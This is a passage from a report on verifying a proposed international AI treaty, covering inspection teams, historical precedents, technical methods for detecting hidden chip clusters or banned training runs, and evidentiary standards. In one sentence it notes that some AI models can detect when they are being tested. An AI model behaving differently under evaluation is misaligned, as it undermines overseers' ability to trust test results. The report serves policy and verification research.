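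Lists of accepted inspectors help only if a suspect can't reject someone on the list once an inspection is announced. The chemical treaty lets members refuse individual inspectors in advance, but a member that has received notice of an inspection may no longer remove anyone from the team. The MIRI draft has no such rule and should probably copy it. The draft also doesn't specify who approves the team in the accuser's place when the inspectorate's own analysis prompted the inspection. Read literally, it would then require only the suspect's approval.

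The chemical treaty goes further and bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team. If an AI treaty did the same, a team investigating an American accusation against China could include no American or Chinese nationals. This would make the team's findings more credible but exclude many of the people who know how very large clusters work.

### Whose inspectors?

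Treaties between two states almost always leave inspections to the states themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution, such as the IAEA or the OPCW, 47.4% of the time.

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and gives the numbers behind the first figure, 58 of 61 mechanisms. The remaining 38 mechanisms were multilateral, and 18 of them used an institution. So even multilateral treaties have relied on the parties' own inspectors slightly more often than on an institution's. The paper counts 31 agreements instead of 33, and neither team explains the difference.

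Negotiators more clearly favoured institutions for investigating suspected cheating. Institutional bodies were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms in the data, but only 21% of all mechanisms. The sample is small, and the data cover what negotiators wrote down without measuring whether it worked.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. Two states can inspect each other, but a hundred states doing so would need arrangements for 4,950 pairs. Findings from a neutral staff are also harder to dismiss as political. The MIRI paper combines the two models, with an international staff for most tasks and American and Chinese inspectors at each approved training run. Using national inspectors is more practical there because its council might never have more than two members.

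An inspectorate would struggle to hire AI experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who build the most advanced models may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also makes staff leave after seven years, so it loses experienced people. Paying 100 specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about three times what the United States owed the OPCW in dues for 2026. Governments could afford that, but paying some inspectors several times as much as their colleagues would be awkward.

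A treaty as strict as MIRI's might make recruitment easier by putting many of these engineers out of work. They would know where an operator could hide a run. But China might not accept an inspector who had spent ten years at an American AI company and hoped to return to it.

### How joint teams have fared

Under the INF Treaty, up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years from 1988, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors lived beside an American one at Magna, Utah. The treaty banned a class of land-based missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. Votkinsk now made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile based on the SS-20, so the Americans checked that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. Contractors ran the Americans' equipment under a government site commander, according to FAS. An AI inspectorate could also hire contractors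 if its pay scales were too low to recruit specialists.

In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about whether CargoScan, an American X-ray machine for checking railcars, was ready for use, and a missile left the plant anyway. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls this a rare low point. James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested personally, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) believed was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. By the end of the month, according to FAS, the two sides had agreed on changes that met Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty allowed CargoScan to do.

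They could settle the dispute quickly partly because they had practice. The site commanders met regularly, and unresolved problems went to the two governments and then to a joint commission in Geneva, FAS reports. Each side also had inspectors in the other's country and wanted to keep them there. The Los Angeles Times (1989) counted 245 American inspection missions and 97 Soviet ones in about the first year, so one more visit was unlikely to seem like an accusation. But the inspectors at Votkinsk had a much easier task than AI inspectors would, because they were looking for a large object that had to leave through a gate, whereas a trained model can be sent out over a network cable.

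The United States, Britain and Russia tried a looser arrangement for **biological sites**. In September 1992, after President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme, the three governments agreed on visits to any non-military biological site in Russia, with sampling and interviews, followed by comparable visits to American and British sites. They left visits to military sites for later negotiation. American and British experts visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts visited sites in the United States and Britain in 1994, including plants owned by Pfizer.

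The visits did not settle the suspicions. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the talks gradually ended in the mid-1990s without agreed rules for visiting them. No neutral body could order access or judge who was right. An AI treaty that exempted military data centres would also leave military sites closed to inspection. The Pfizer visits also show that a government asking to see its rival's sites may have to open its own companies' sites in return, which those companies may oppose.

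A visit to **Kumchang-ri** in North Korea had a clearer result. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that a huge underground site would house a secret reactor or plutonium plant, in breach of the 1994 deal. After months of negotiation, in which North Korea demanded money, an American team visited in May 1999. It found empty tunnels, and the State Department concluded that they were unsuitable for either purpose. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

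The team was entirely American, but few people had reason to doubt its finding because it cleared a country its own government had accused. A national team that found a violation would have been less convincing to outsiders. North Korea had nine months to remove equipment, but the visit was still informative because a tunnel's shape is hard to change in that time. An empty warehouse in China would prove much less, because its owner could have moved 2,000 chips out in a few trucks.

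The **joint investigation team on flight MH17** is the only one of these four examples in which several states gathered and assessed evidence together. A missile destroyed the Malaysia Airlines plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine pooled witness statements, intercepted calls, photographs and missile parts. In 2018 they announced that the missile launcher had come from a Russian army brigade. A Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022.

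Russia, which denied any role, was not a member of the team and could not block its work, but it vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in 2015 and never handed over the suspects. It also called the team biased because Ukraine, a party to the war, was a member. In 2019 the prime minister of Malaysia, which was also a member, dismissed the accusations against Russia as political.

The investigators succeeded without Russia's cooperation because much of the evidence was outside Russia. The wreckage lay in Ukraine, where local people had filmed the launcher on the road. If China refused entry to the warehouse, a joint team would have less evidence, mainly sellers' records, satellite images, intercepted messages and testimony from anyone who had left the project and the country.

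## What would inspectors need to see at a suspected site?

Suppose China admits inspectors to the warehouse where the United States thinks it is hiding 2,000 AI chips. They only have to find out whether the chips are there, and most of that work would be familiar to a customs officer or an auditor. Inspecting a declared data centre is harder, because inspectors have to find out what the chips computed, perhaps weeks earlier, and parts of that job are still research problems.

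### Finding chips at an undeclared site

The team would first secure the perimeter so that nothing leaves unrecorded. Nvidia's standard server holds eight H100s, so 2,000 chips would fill 250 servers, or about 60 racks. Guards at the gate would notice anyone removing that hardware, but not someone sending a trained model out over the network. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a 10-gigabit line can transmit that in under three minutes. Inspectors would therefore want the operator to unplug the outside cables but leave the power on, because the chips' working memory may hold evidence and loses its contents when the power is cut. An operator could destroy that evidence by switching off the building and citing safety, so the treaty would have to forbid this in advance.

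Inspectors could also preserve the storage drives without examining their contents. They would compute a hash of each drive (the short string used in cryptographic commitments), take the hashes away and leave the drives under seal. If the two governments later agreed to examine the drives, the hashes would show whether anyone had altered the data. If the drives were encrypted, the inspectors would still need the key to read them.

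Inspectors would next need to count the AI chips. A meter clamped around a rack's power cable shows which racks to open, because a server that holds eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, while an ordinary office server usually draws less than one. Labels are weak evidence because anyone can swap them, but an engineer who removes the heat sink can immediately recognise an AI chip by its large processor with stacks of memory beside it.

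The MIRI draft allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, so finding a third server with eight H100s would prove a breach. Inspectors would need to count all the chips to judge how serious the breach is, because 24 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 2,000 would need about two weeks.

Serial numbers could connect chips at the suspected site to their seller, or to a declared site that is supposed to have them. If the operator says some missing chips are at another declared site, inspectors may be able to check without travelling there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds for the round trip is at most about 200 kilometres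 away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Export inspectors don't yet use this method, though it needs no new technology.

If the chips are gone, electricity bills would be more useful to inspectors than leftover cabling and cooling pipes, because inspectors could use them to calculate the most computing that could have taken place. An H100 with its share of the cooling uses about 1 kilowatt, so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, and a banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 kilowatt-hours. A warehouse that has used only 50,000 kilowatt-hours since the treaty took effect cannot have hosted such a run on H100s. Five million kilowatt-hours would be enough for seven runs, but the electricity could also have been used for something else, such as mining bitcoin. Newer chips perform more computation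 per kilowatt-hour, so inspectors would have to assume the most efficient ones on the market. They would also have to look for generators and fuel deliveries, because electricity generated on site would not appear on the bills.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for checking limits on AI research, several of which would also help inspectors at a hidden cluster. One is an international search warrant for buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge accepted by the host state. Purchase records could show how many chips arrived, even if someone has since moved them. The owner could forge invoices, but every forgery involves another person who might talk.

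The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors a right to interview staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher is unlikely to admit a violation in front of that official. Private interviews are hard to arrange. In Iraq, UN inspectors had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews by 7 March 2003, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Lie detectors would not solve the problem, because scientists have not established that they work reliably as a screening tool. Inspectors would do better to question people separately and compare their answers with one another and with the invoices.

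*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, treats inspections for hidden clusters as only a supplement to stronger methods, mainly because the search before an inspection could miss an underwater site or work split among many small sites. Once inspectors have the right address and are inside, the ordinary methods should work well if the chips are still there.

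### Reconstructing what declared chips computed

At a declared site, a state could disguise a banned run as lawful work or leave it out of the records. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between checking whether the declared work took place as described and checking whether the chips did anything else. Doing one check very well is of little use if the other is weak, because a cheater will exploit the weaker one.

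Inspectors can most easily start with the operator's logs. A data centre's scheduling software records each job, who ordered it, which chips it used, and when it started and stopped. Scher proposes that developers keep such records, along with code changes and meeting notes, and show inspectors a selection on request. This system is easy to set up but gives weaker evidence than auditors working inside the company. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also makes the general point that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. If the operator sent the inspectorate a hash of each day's log, it could not rewrite the log after an accusation without being detected, but it could still write a false entry on the day.

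If inspectors control the meters, they can measure a site's power use without relying on the operator's honesty. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for days, with brief dips in power use when they save the model, while the power used to serve customers varies with demand. Baker and colleagues think such readings may distinguish training from serving, but they are too coarse to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

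During training, chips also exchange data constantly. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should have produced. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre to cover all the traffic between chips, and part of that hardware comes in the same package as the chip. Inspectors also couldn't use encrypted traffic without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores a related approach, recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides would have to trust. Neither meters nor taps can settle a suspicion about last month unless they were already installed by then.

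Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a fault. A checkpoint shows how many parameters the model has. For common designs, inspectors can then estimate the size of the run from a standard approximation, in which tokens are the word fragments the model trained on:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which the MIRI draft would permit with approval. Training the same model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the draft would ban. The two checkpoints would be the same size, so inspectors would also need reliable evidence of how much data the model was trained on to tell whether it broke the ban.

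Scher also suggests testing models for abilities that their declared training does not explain. A surprising result would justify a closer look, but researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from its training, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Inspectors can test the records against one another by rerunning part of the work. They pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, load the earlier one, feed it the data that the operator says came next, and run the declared code. The result should be close to the later checkpoint, but it may not match exactly, because chips that work in parallel can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspectors must therefore choose a tolerance that an honest operator's records will pass.

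Inspectors don't have to rerun every segment. Suppose a declared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP has 1,000 such segments, and the operator has invented 10% of them. Rerunning 29 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one invented segment, and 1,000 H100s could finish the reruns in about 16 hours. If only 1% are invented, inspectors need to rerun about 260 segments for the same chance, which is more than a quarter of the original run.

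The operator may also be able to forge checkpoints and data that pass this test without having done the training. Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries as an unsolved research problem. They also note that if inspectors rerun Chinese work on Chinese chips, the chips might contain a hidden feature that produces the expected answer. Converting the code to run on other chips would reduce this risk, but simulating the original chips in full would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation.

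A perfect match would show that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a banned run of 10^24 FLOP takes about a tenth of a month's capacity. The operator could hide one by reporting that every lawful job that month took about 11% longer than it did. Reruns would expose this if inspectors could estimate, to within a few per cent, how long each job should have taken. Hiding a run of 10^23 FLOP, the post-training ceiling, would require overstating job times by only about 1%, which ordinary faults and delays could easily explain.

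### What works today

The table separates methods that inspectors could use after a suspicion arises from those that depend on earlier preparation.

| Evidence | Where it helps | Preparation needed before the event | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and serial numbers | Both | None for counting; a register for tracing | Usable now |
| Electricity and purchase records | Both | None beyond normal bookkeeping | Usable now, if the state hands them over |
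| Interviews | Both | None | Usable now; success against trained liars is unclear |
| Operator's logs | Declared site | The operator must keep them | Usable now, but easy to falsify |
| Power sensors | Declared site | Sensors on chips or racks | Meters exist; precise analysis is research |
| Network taps | Declared site | Taps on the cables | Partial coverage is nearer; full coverage is research |
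| Checkpoints and reruns | Declared site | The operator must keep models, data and code | Simple checks are possible; resisting forgery is research |
| Records signed by the chips | Declared site | Secure chips | Research |

The evidence in the last row would be the most direct. A chip's built-in security features could force it to sign a record of each job, including the code and data it used. But Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could resist a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security features. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

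In 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computing would be impossible to verify if governments adopted them then, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their forecast assumes two difficulties, that developers could train efficiently across many small sites and that inspectors would have to check even very sensitive work. The effort would include making new monitoring hardware and installing it in data centres. Amodo describes work on some of these tools in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The group says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

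Even the finished tools may not be sensitive enough for a treaty as strict as MIRI's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets the goal of detecting work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, which is four times MIRI's general ceiling and 40 times its post-training ceiling, so a system that met the paper's standard could still miss a banned run.

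Chinese and Western researchers jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) on 24 November 2026. The paper, which does not commit either government to anything, distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. If the labels have their ordinary meaning, interviews and site visits would be oversight, reruns would be a form of proof, and sensors and secure chips would be infrastructure. An investigation that began this year would have to rely mostly on oversight. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

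### Why a state might refuse even if it is innocent

Inspectors need a company's code, data and model to rerun its training, and these are probably the most valuable things the company owns. Even a meter reading may be sensitive at a data centre that also does military work.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem explains why arms control is so rare. Two rivals might both gain from having fewer weapons, but neither will agree unless it can see enough to notice the other cheating. Neither will let the other see so much that it learns where to strike in a war. A deal is therefore possible only if:

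access needed to detect cheating ≤ access the host can safely allow

When permitted and forbidden work are done in the same building, inspectors need more access, but the host can safely allow less. The two sides may then fail to agree even if both want the limit and neither intends to cheat.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, applies the argument to AI. It places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian life, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A cluster is an industrial plant that is easy to spot, but its chips may serve customers one day and intelligence analysts the next. Monitors could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work.

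Daley expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying will release less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the treaty within the rival state then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because software that can find a banned run in a set of power readings can also find military secrets in them. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored readings with the software available in ten years.

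His example is the negotiation for a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

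The trade-off is much less severe at an undeclared site. Counting chips reveals little about how anyone uses them, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The main danger is a false alarm that leads inspectors looking for AI chips into a secret code-breaking centre. Coe and Vaynman's argument is strong at declared sites, because the evidence that would clear the operator is often the same information the operator needs to keep secret.

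*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more optimistic. It concludes from the nuclear record that, if governments prepare, the foreseeable problems of checking AI chips could be reduced to a level that earlier negotiators managed. Preparing would include developing secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing private information. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop a treaty before technical problems do.

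### Managed access and sealed instruments

Existing treaties usually protect a host's secrets through managed access. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off its computers. At the warehouse, China could cover everything except the server racks, and the inspectors would still see almost everything they needed. At a declared data centre, logging off the computers would hide what is in dispute. An AI treaty would therefore need its own list of what the host may hide, which might include customers' names and the contents of files but never the job records or the power readings.

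The chemical treaty's managed-access rules also let the host limit how many rooms inspectors may enter, with the inspectors choosing the rooms at random. If they may enter 20 of 100 rooms and all the hidden chips are in one, the chance of finding the chips is 20%. If the chips are spread over ten rooms, the chance is about 90%. Random access therefore works poorly against a small, tightly packed cluster.

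Sealed instruments let inspectors measure something without seeing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a device used under the INF Treaty that distinguished missile types by the neutrons they emitted. The banned SS-20 carried three warheads and the permitted SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could check a missile without opening its container. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an instrument that would reveal less, measuring plutonium from weapons behind a barrier and showing only a red or green light. The governments never put it into regular use.

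The same paper argues that AI has no comparable test for whether a system might do harm. A FLOP ceiling is easier to check because sensors can measure the electricity and time that computing uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design for the sensors, scan each one, take some apart and keep them all off the internet. After the hidden antennas in Iraq, a host state would probably insist on all of this.

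Inspectors, by contrast, worry that the host has rigged the device to give false readings that hide a violation. Random checks of the seals would reduce this risk but not remove it. Even a sensor that nobody has tampered with measures the chips from outside, so inspectors still have to infer what the chips are computing from the electricity they use, and they may get it wrong.

### Inspectors who report only yes or no

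Inspectors could also examine secret material but take away only a verdict. Baker and colleagues describe a small computer cluster in a double enclosure. The inspectorate supplies and runs the computers in the inner room, so it can trust the result. The host controls the outer room, blocks radio signals and checks everyone who leaves, so it can be sure that no files escape. The operator loads its code, data and checkpoints onto the cluster, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the work. They report only whether the work matches its declaration. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have verified, possibly in a neutral country.

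A security feature called Confidential Computing could do the same job on suitable chips. Both sides approve a program in advance, each supplies its data in encrypted form, and the hardware releases only the result the program allows. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version for safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But those partners were willing, and a state with something to hide would be more likely to attack the hardware.

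AI could replace some human inspectors. Scher suggests software that reads a company's code and reports only signs of forbidden research. MIRI also thinks AI might classify a site's work without leaking sensitive data. The inspectorate would have to make sure the software read all the code and that nobody had written code to fool it.

A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit, and a 200-gigabyte model contains 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model this way. But one bit can still be valuable if it reveals whether a rival uses a particular training method. Daley adds that a long series of individually harmless answers might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He wants hosts to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls "filterability", but concedes that nobody knows whether this is possible against a hostile state.

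The loss of certainty mostly affects those who are not present for the test. If the result is "no match", the accused state will demand to know why, and the inspectors may have promised not to say. If the result is "match", other governments have to trust that the test was sound. Publishing the test would help them judge it, but it would also help a cheater prepare for it. The treaty could allow a panel that both sides trust to see more when a test fails, which would reduce the problem but sacrifice some secrecy.

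### Lighter access at military sites

The United States and China seem very unlikely to accept more than the lighter access that the MIRI draft proposes for sensitive sites. Suppose inspectors at a military data centre may count the chips and read the electricity meter but may not see logs, code or models. If they find 5,000 H100s working steadily, those chips could complete five runs of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Lawful intelligence work could use as much electricity, so the inspectors could rule out a banned run only if the site had been nearly idle.

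Yes-or-no checks would recover some of this certainty if the military trusted the enclosure enough to run classified work in it. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible, so that ordinary military work, such as supply planning or payroll, could run where inspectors have fuller access.

A treaty could also limit how many chips each country may keep at sites where inspectors have less access. Inspectors could check that limit by counting the chips, without examining what they are used for. But even 1,000 H100s, probably too few for a modern military, could finish a banned training run in 29 days.

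## How much evidence would be enough?

Suppose inspectors reach the warehouse in western China and find heavy power cables, a large cooling system and no AI chips. The operator says it mined bitcoin there until last month. The executive council would have to decide whether these findings and the American intelligence that led to the inspection together show that China had an undeclared cluster. Because a guilty state would have removed the best evidence and an innocent one may be unable to prove its innocence, the treaty should specify in advance how sure the council has to be.

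### The costs of being wrong

The council can make two mistakes. It can act against an innocent state, or fail to act against a guilty one. How sure it should be depends on which mistake does more harm. Let p be the probability that the state broke the treaty, F the harm of acting if it did not, and M the harm of holding back if it did. Acting then does less harm on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M)

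An unnecessary inspection costs some money, reduces goodwill, and may expose a few secrets, while ignoring a real cluster leaves it running. If ignoring a real cluster is nine times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, the council should open an inquiry whenever the probability of a violation is above 10%.

A finding of violation needs more evidence. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, such a finding allows the council to call for sanctions or make the state give up AI hardware. A false finding would punish an honest state and give other members a reason to distrust the system, whereas a council that wrongly holds back can keep investigating. If a false finding is four times as bad as a delayed one, the council should be at least 80% sure.

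Bombing a data centre could kill people and start a war. If bombing an innocent site is 19 times as bad as leaving a guilty one alone for the moment, a government should be at least 95% sure a site is guilty before bombing it.

These ratios are invented, and governments would disagree about them. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A government that shared their fears might set M so high that a slight suspicion would justify an attack. But most violations of their draft would not lead immediately to superintelligence, since companies had already completed runs larger than 10^24 FLOP by 2025, although this argument weakens as algorithms improve. Bombing a nuclear power by mistake could also kill millions. And an attack should be compared with the best alternative, such as a second inspection, rather than with doing nothing.

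Milder measures need less certainty. Extra monitoring does little harm to an innocent state, so it could be justified on weaker evidence than a finding of violation requires. But Article XI lists extra monitoring, like sanctions, among the measures the council may take after determining that there was a violation.

### The standards in use

The MIRI draft requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection and "credible evidence" for Protective Actions such as sabotage or a military strike. The articles that use these phrases don't explain what "credible" means, and Article XI gives no standard for finding a violation, so it is unclear whether a state needs more proof to bomb a data centre than the council needs to criticise its owner. Article XII says that Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The attacker must also publish a statement naming its targets,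 but the statement doesn't have to include the evidence.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, uses the standard of "reasonable grounds". Its first report, OPCW (2020), describes how the team combined material from governments and other bodies with its own interviews, laboratory results and studies of munition fragments, and weighed it all together. For its report on Douma, OPCW (2023), the team also tested several possible explanations of the attack against the evidence. A later report, OPCW (2026), applies the same standard to a chlorine attack near a hospital in Kafr Zeita and says that international fact-finding bodies consistently use it.

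Nobody has attached a percentage to "reasonable grounds", but lawyers generally take the phrase to mean less proof than a criminal conviction requires. That lower standard suits a team that can identify who was responsible but can't punish them. When the OPCW released the Douma report, its Director-General, Fernando Arias, said it was "up to the international community to take action".

The IAEA can report that it is unable to give assurance, as it has done over Iran's uranium, and its Board can act on that report even if the agency hasn't decided whether the state cheated. Article VII of the MIRI draft has a similar rule for declared sites. If inspectors can't get "sufficient assurance" that chips are not doing banned work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

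This rule avoids an accusation, but it penalises the operator for the weakness of the inspectors' tools. At a large site, no current method can reliably detect a run at the post-training ceiling. If sufficient assurance meant ruling out such a run, most large data centres would have to close. The treaty would need to specify how large a run inspectors must be able to exclude, and with what probability.

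### When the accused state controls the evidence

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, faced this problem in its first case. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav ships, which left port shortly before the explosions. The International Court of Justice (1949) ruled that this did not prove where the ships had put the mines, and that so grave a charge required more certainty.

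The court nevertheless held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew, either. But the judges reasoned that a state often can't get direct proof from territory that another state controls, so it may rely more freely on indirect evidence. The inference drawn from that evidence must still leave no room for reasonable doubt.

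Several facts supported the inference. Albania had been watching the channel closely for months. Laying the mines would have kept ships close to the coast for at least two hours. The court's experts also sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and the observers saw and heard it.

The judges said that controlling a territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof to the controlling state. They also said that a state can't answer questions about unlawful acts on its territory simply by pleading ignorance. *Corfu Channel Case*, a law journal's editorial comment on the judgment, argues that the ruling shifted the burden in practice.

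An AI treaty's council could reason the same way about the empty warehouse. Suppose the warehouse's electricity bills show 1.4 million kilowatt-hours in a month, about what 2,000 H100s would use, and China's register is missing about 2,000 chips. Bitcoin mining could explain the electricity, but a genuine mining company should be able to show its earnings and the purchase records for its machines. If the operator can't, mining becomes a much less likely explanation.

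The International Court of Justice set a stricter test when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide. According to its *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive", while the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide required "a high level of certainty". The court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide but not for committing it, because Bosnia had not proved that charge.

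In both cases the accuser failed to prove the gravest charge but succeeded with a lesser one. An AI treaty could allow for this by treating an undeclared cluster and a banned training run as separate charges, since inspectors may be able to prove only the first. The MIRI draft makes violations easier to establish by not requiring proof of intent, which was the hardest thing to prove in the Bosnian case. The court accepted that mass killings had taken place in many parts of Bosnia, but it was not convinced that the killers outside Srebrenica had intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group.

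The full judgment, International Court of Justice (2007), also explains why the same evidence can be enough at one stage and too weak at another. The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia could issue an international arrest warrant on reasonable grounds, usually without hearing the accused, but could convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In August 2005 it refused to dismiss a genocide charge against the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik halfway through his trial, but a year later it acquitted him of genocide. The International Court of Justice therefore gave no weight to the tribunal's early rulings but treated its final findings as highly persuasive.

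An executive council should be similarly careful with a reasonable-grounds report, especially if the accused state has not had a proper chance to answer it. The thoroughness of the investigation matters as much as the name of the standard. The OPCW's team spent two years investigating Douma, far longer than a prosecutor normally needs to get a warrant.

### A worked case

Suppose the council has three pieces of evidence about the warehouse: a shortfall in China's chip accounts, satellite images of a suspicious building, and an insider's report of a hidden cluster. Members can combine these using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as new evidence arrives.

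The members first need a starting probability, which they might base on how often states have cheated on similar treaties. If they choose 5%, then of 20,000 imaginary situations like this one, 1,000 would involve a violation and 19,000 would not. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how often it would appear in cases with a violation and in cases without one, and they set aside the cases in which it would not appear.

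| Evidence | How often it appears if guilty / innocent | Guilty cases left | Innocent cases left | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1,000 | 19,000 | 5% |
| Chip shortfall | 60% / 20% | 600 | 3,800 | 14% |
| Suspicious building | 40% / 10% | 240 | 380 | 39% |
| Insider's report | 50% / 5% | 120 | 19 | 86% |

The probability in each row is the number of guilty cases divided by all the cases left, so the last one is 120 / 139. Only the ratio between the two percentages affects the result. The shortfall is three times likelier if there is a violation, the building four times and the report ten times. A shorter calculation therefore gives the same answer:

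odds of a violation = (5 / 95) × 3 × 4 × 10 ≈ 6.3 to 1, or about 86%

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the three pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that, once it is settled whether China is guilty, seeing one makes the others no more or less likely. That may be false. The insider might work in the office that keeps the chip register and might have guessed that there was a hidden cluster because of the same missing chips. The shortfall would then add nothing to the insider's report, and the council should count only the building and the report:

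odds of a violation = (5 / 95) × 4 × 10 ≈ 2.1 to 1, or about 68%

If the council must be 80% sure before ruling that a violation occurred, the evidence is sufficient only in the first calculation. Members would therefore need to know how the insider learned about the cluster before voting.

Now suppose the three pieces of evidence are independent after all, and inspectors visit the warehouse. They have a 70% chance of finding a real violation, because the chips may have been moved by then. Suppose they find nothing. They would have found something in 84 of the 120 guilty cases, so 36 remain. All 19 innocent cases remain, assuming inspectors never mistake an innocent site for a guilty one. The probability of a violation is then 36 / 55, or about 65%.

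A clean inspection thus counts in China's favor but does not clear it, because the probability of a violation is still 65%. The council would have good reason to order another inspection, but not to rule that China had violated the treaty. Four clean inspections in all would bring the probability back to about 5%, if each had an independent 70% chance of detecting a violation. If China could move the chips before every visit, the later inspections would be much weaker evidence.

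All these inputs are judgments. If the starting probability is 1% instead of 5%, the three pieces of evidence raise it to 55%. If it is 20%, they raise it to 97%. With the original 5%, the result falls from 86% to 76% if the insider's report is only five times as likely in a guilty case as in an innocent one. A member friendly to China and one friendly to the United States could reach very different answers without either making an arithmetic mistake. They might still agree on what to do next, since 55% and 97% are both far above the 10% needed for an inspection. The calculation is most useful for showing members where they disagree, and it would be a mistake to decide the case by the final percentage.

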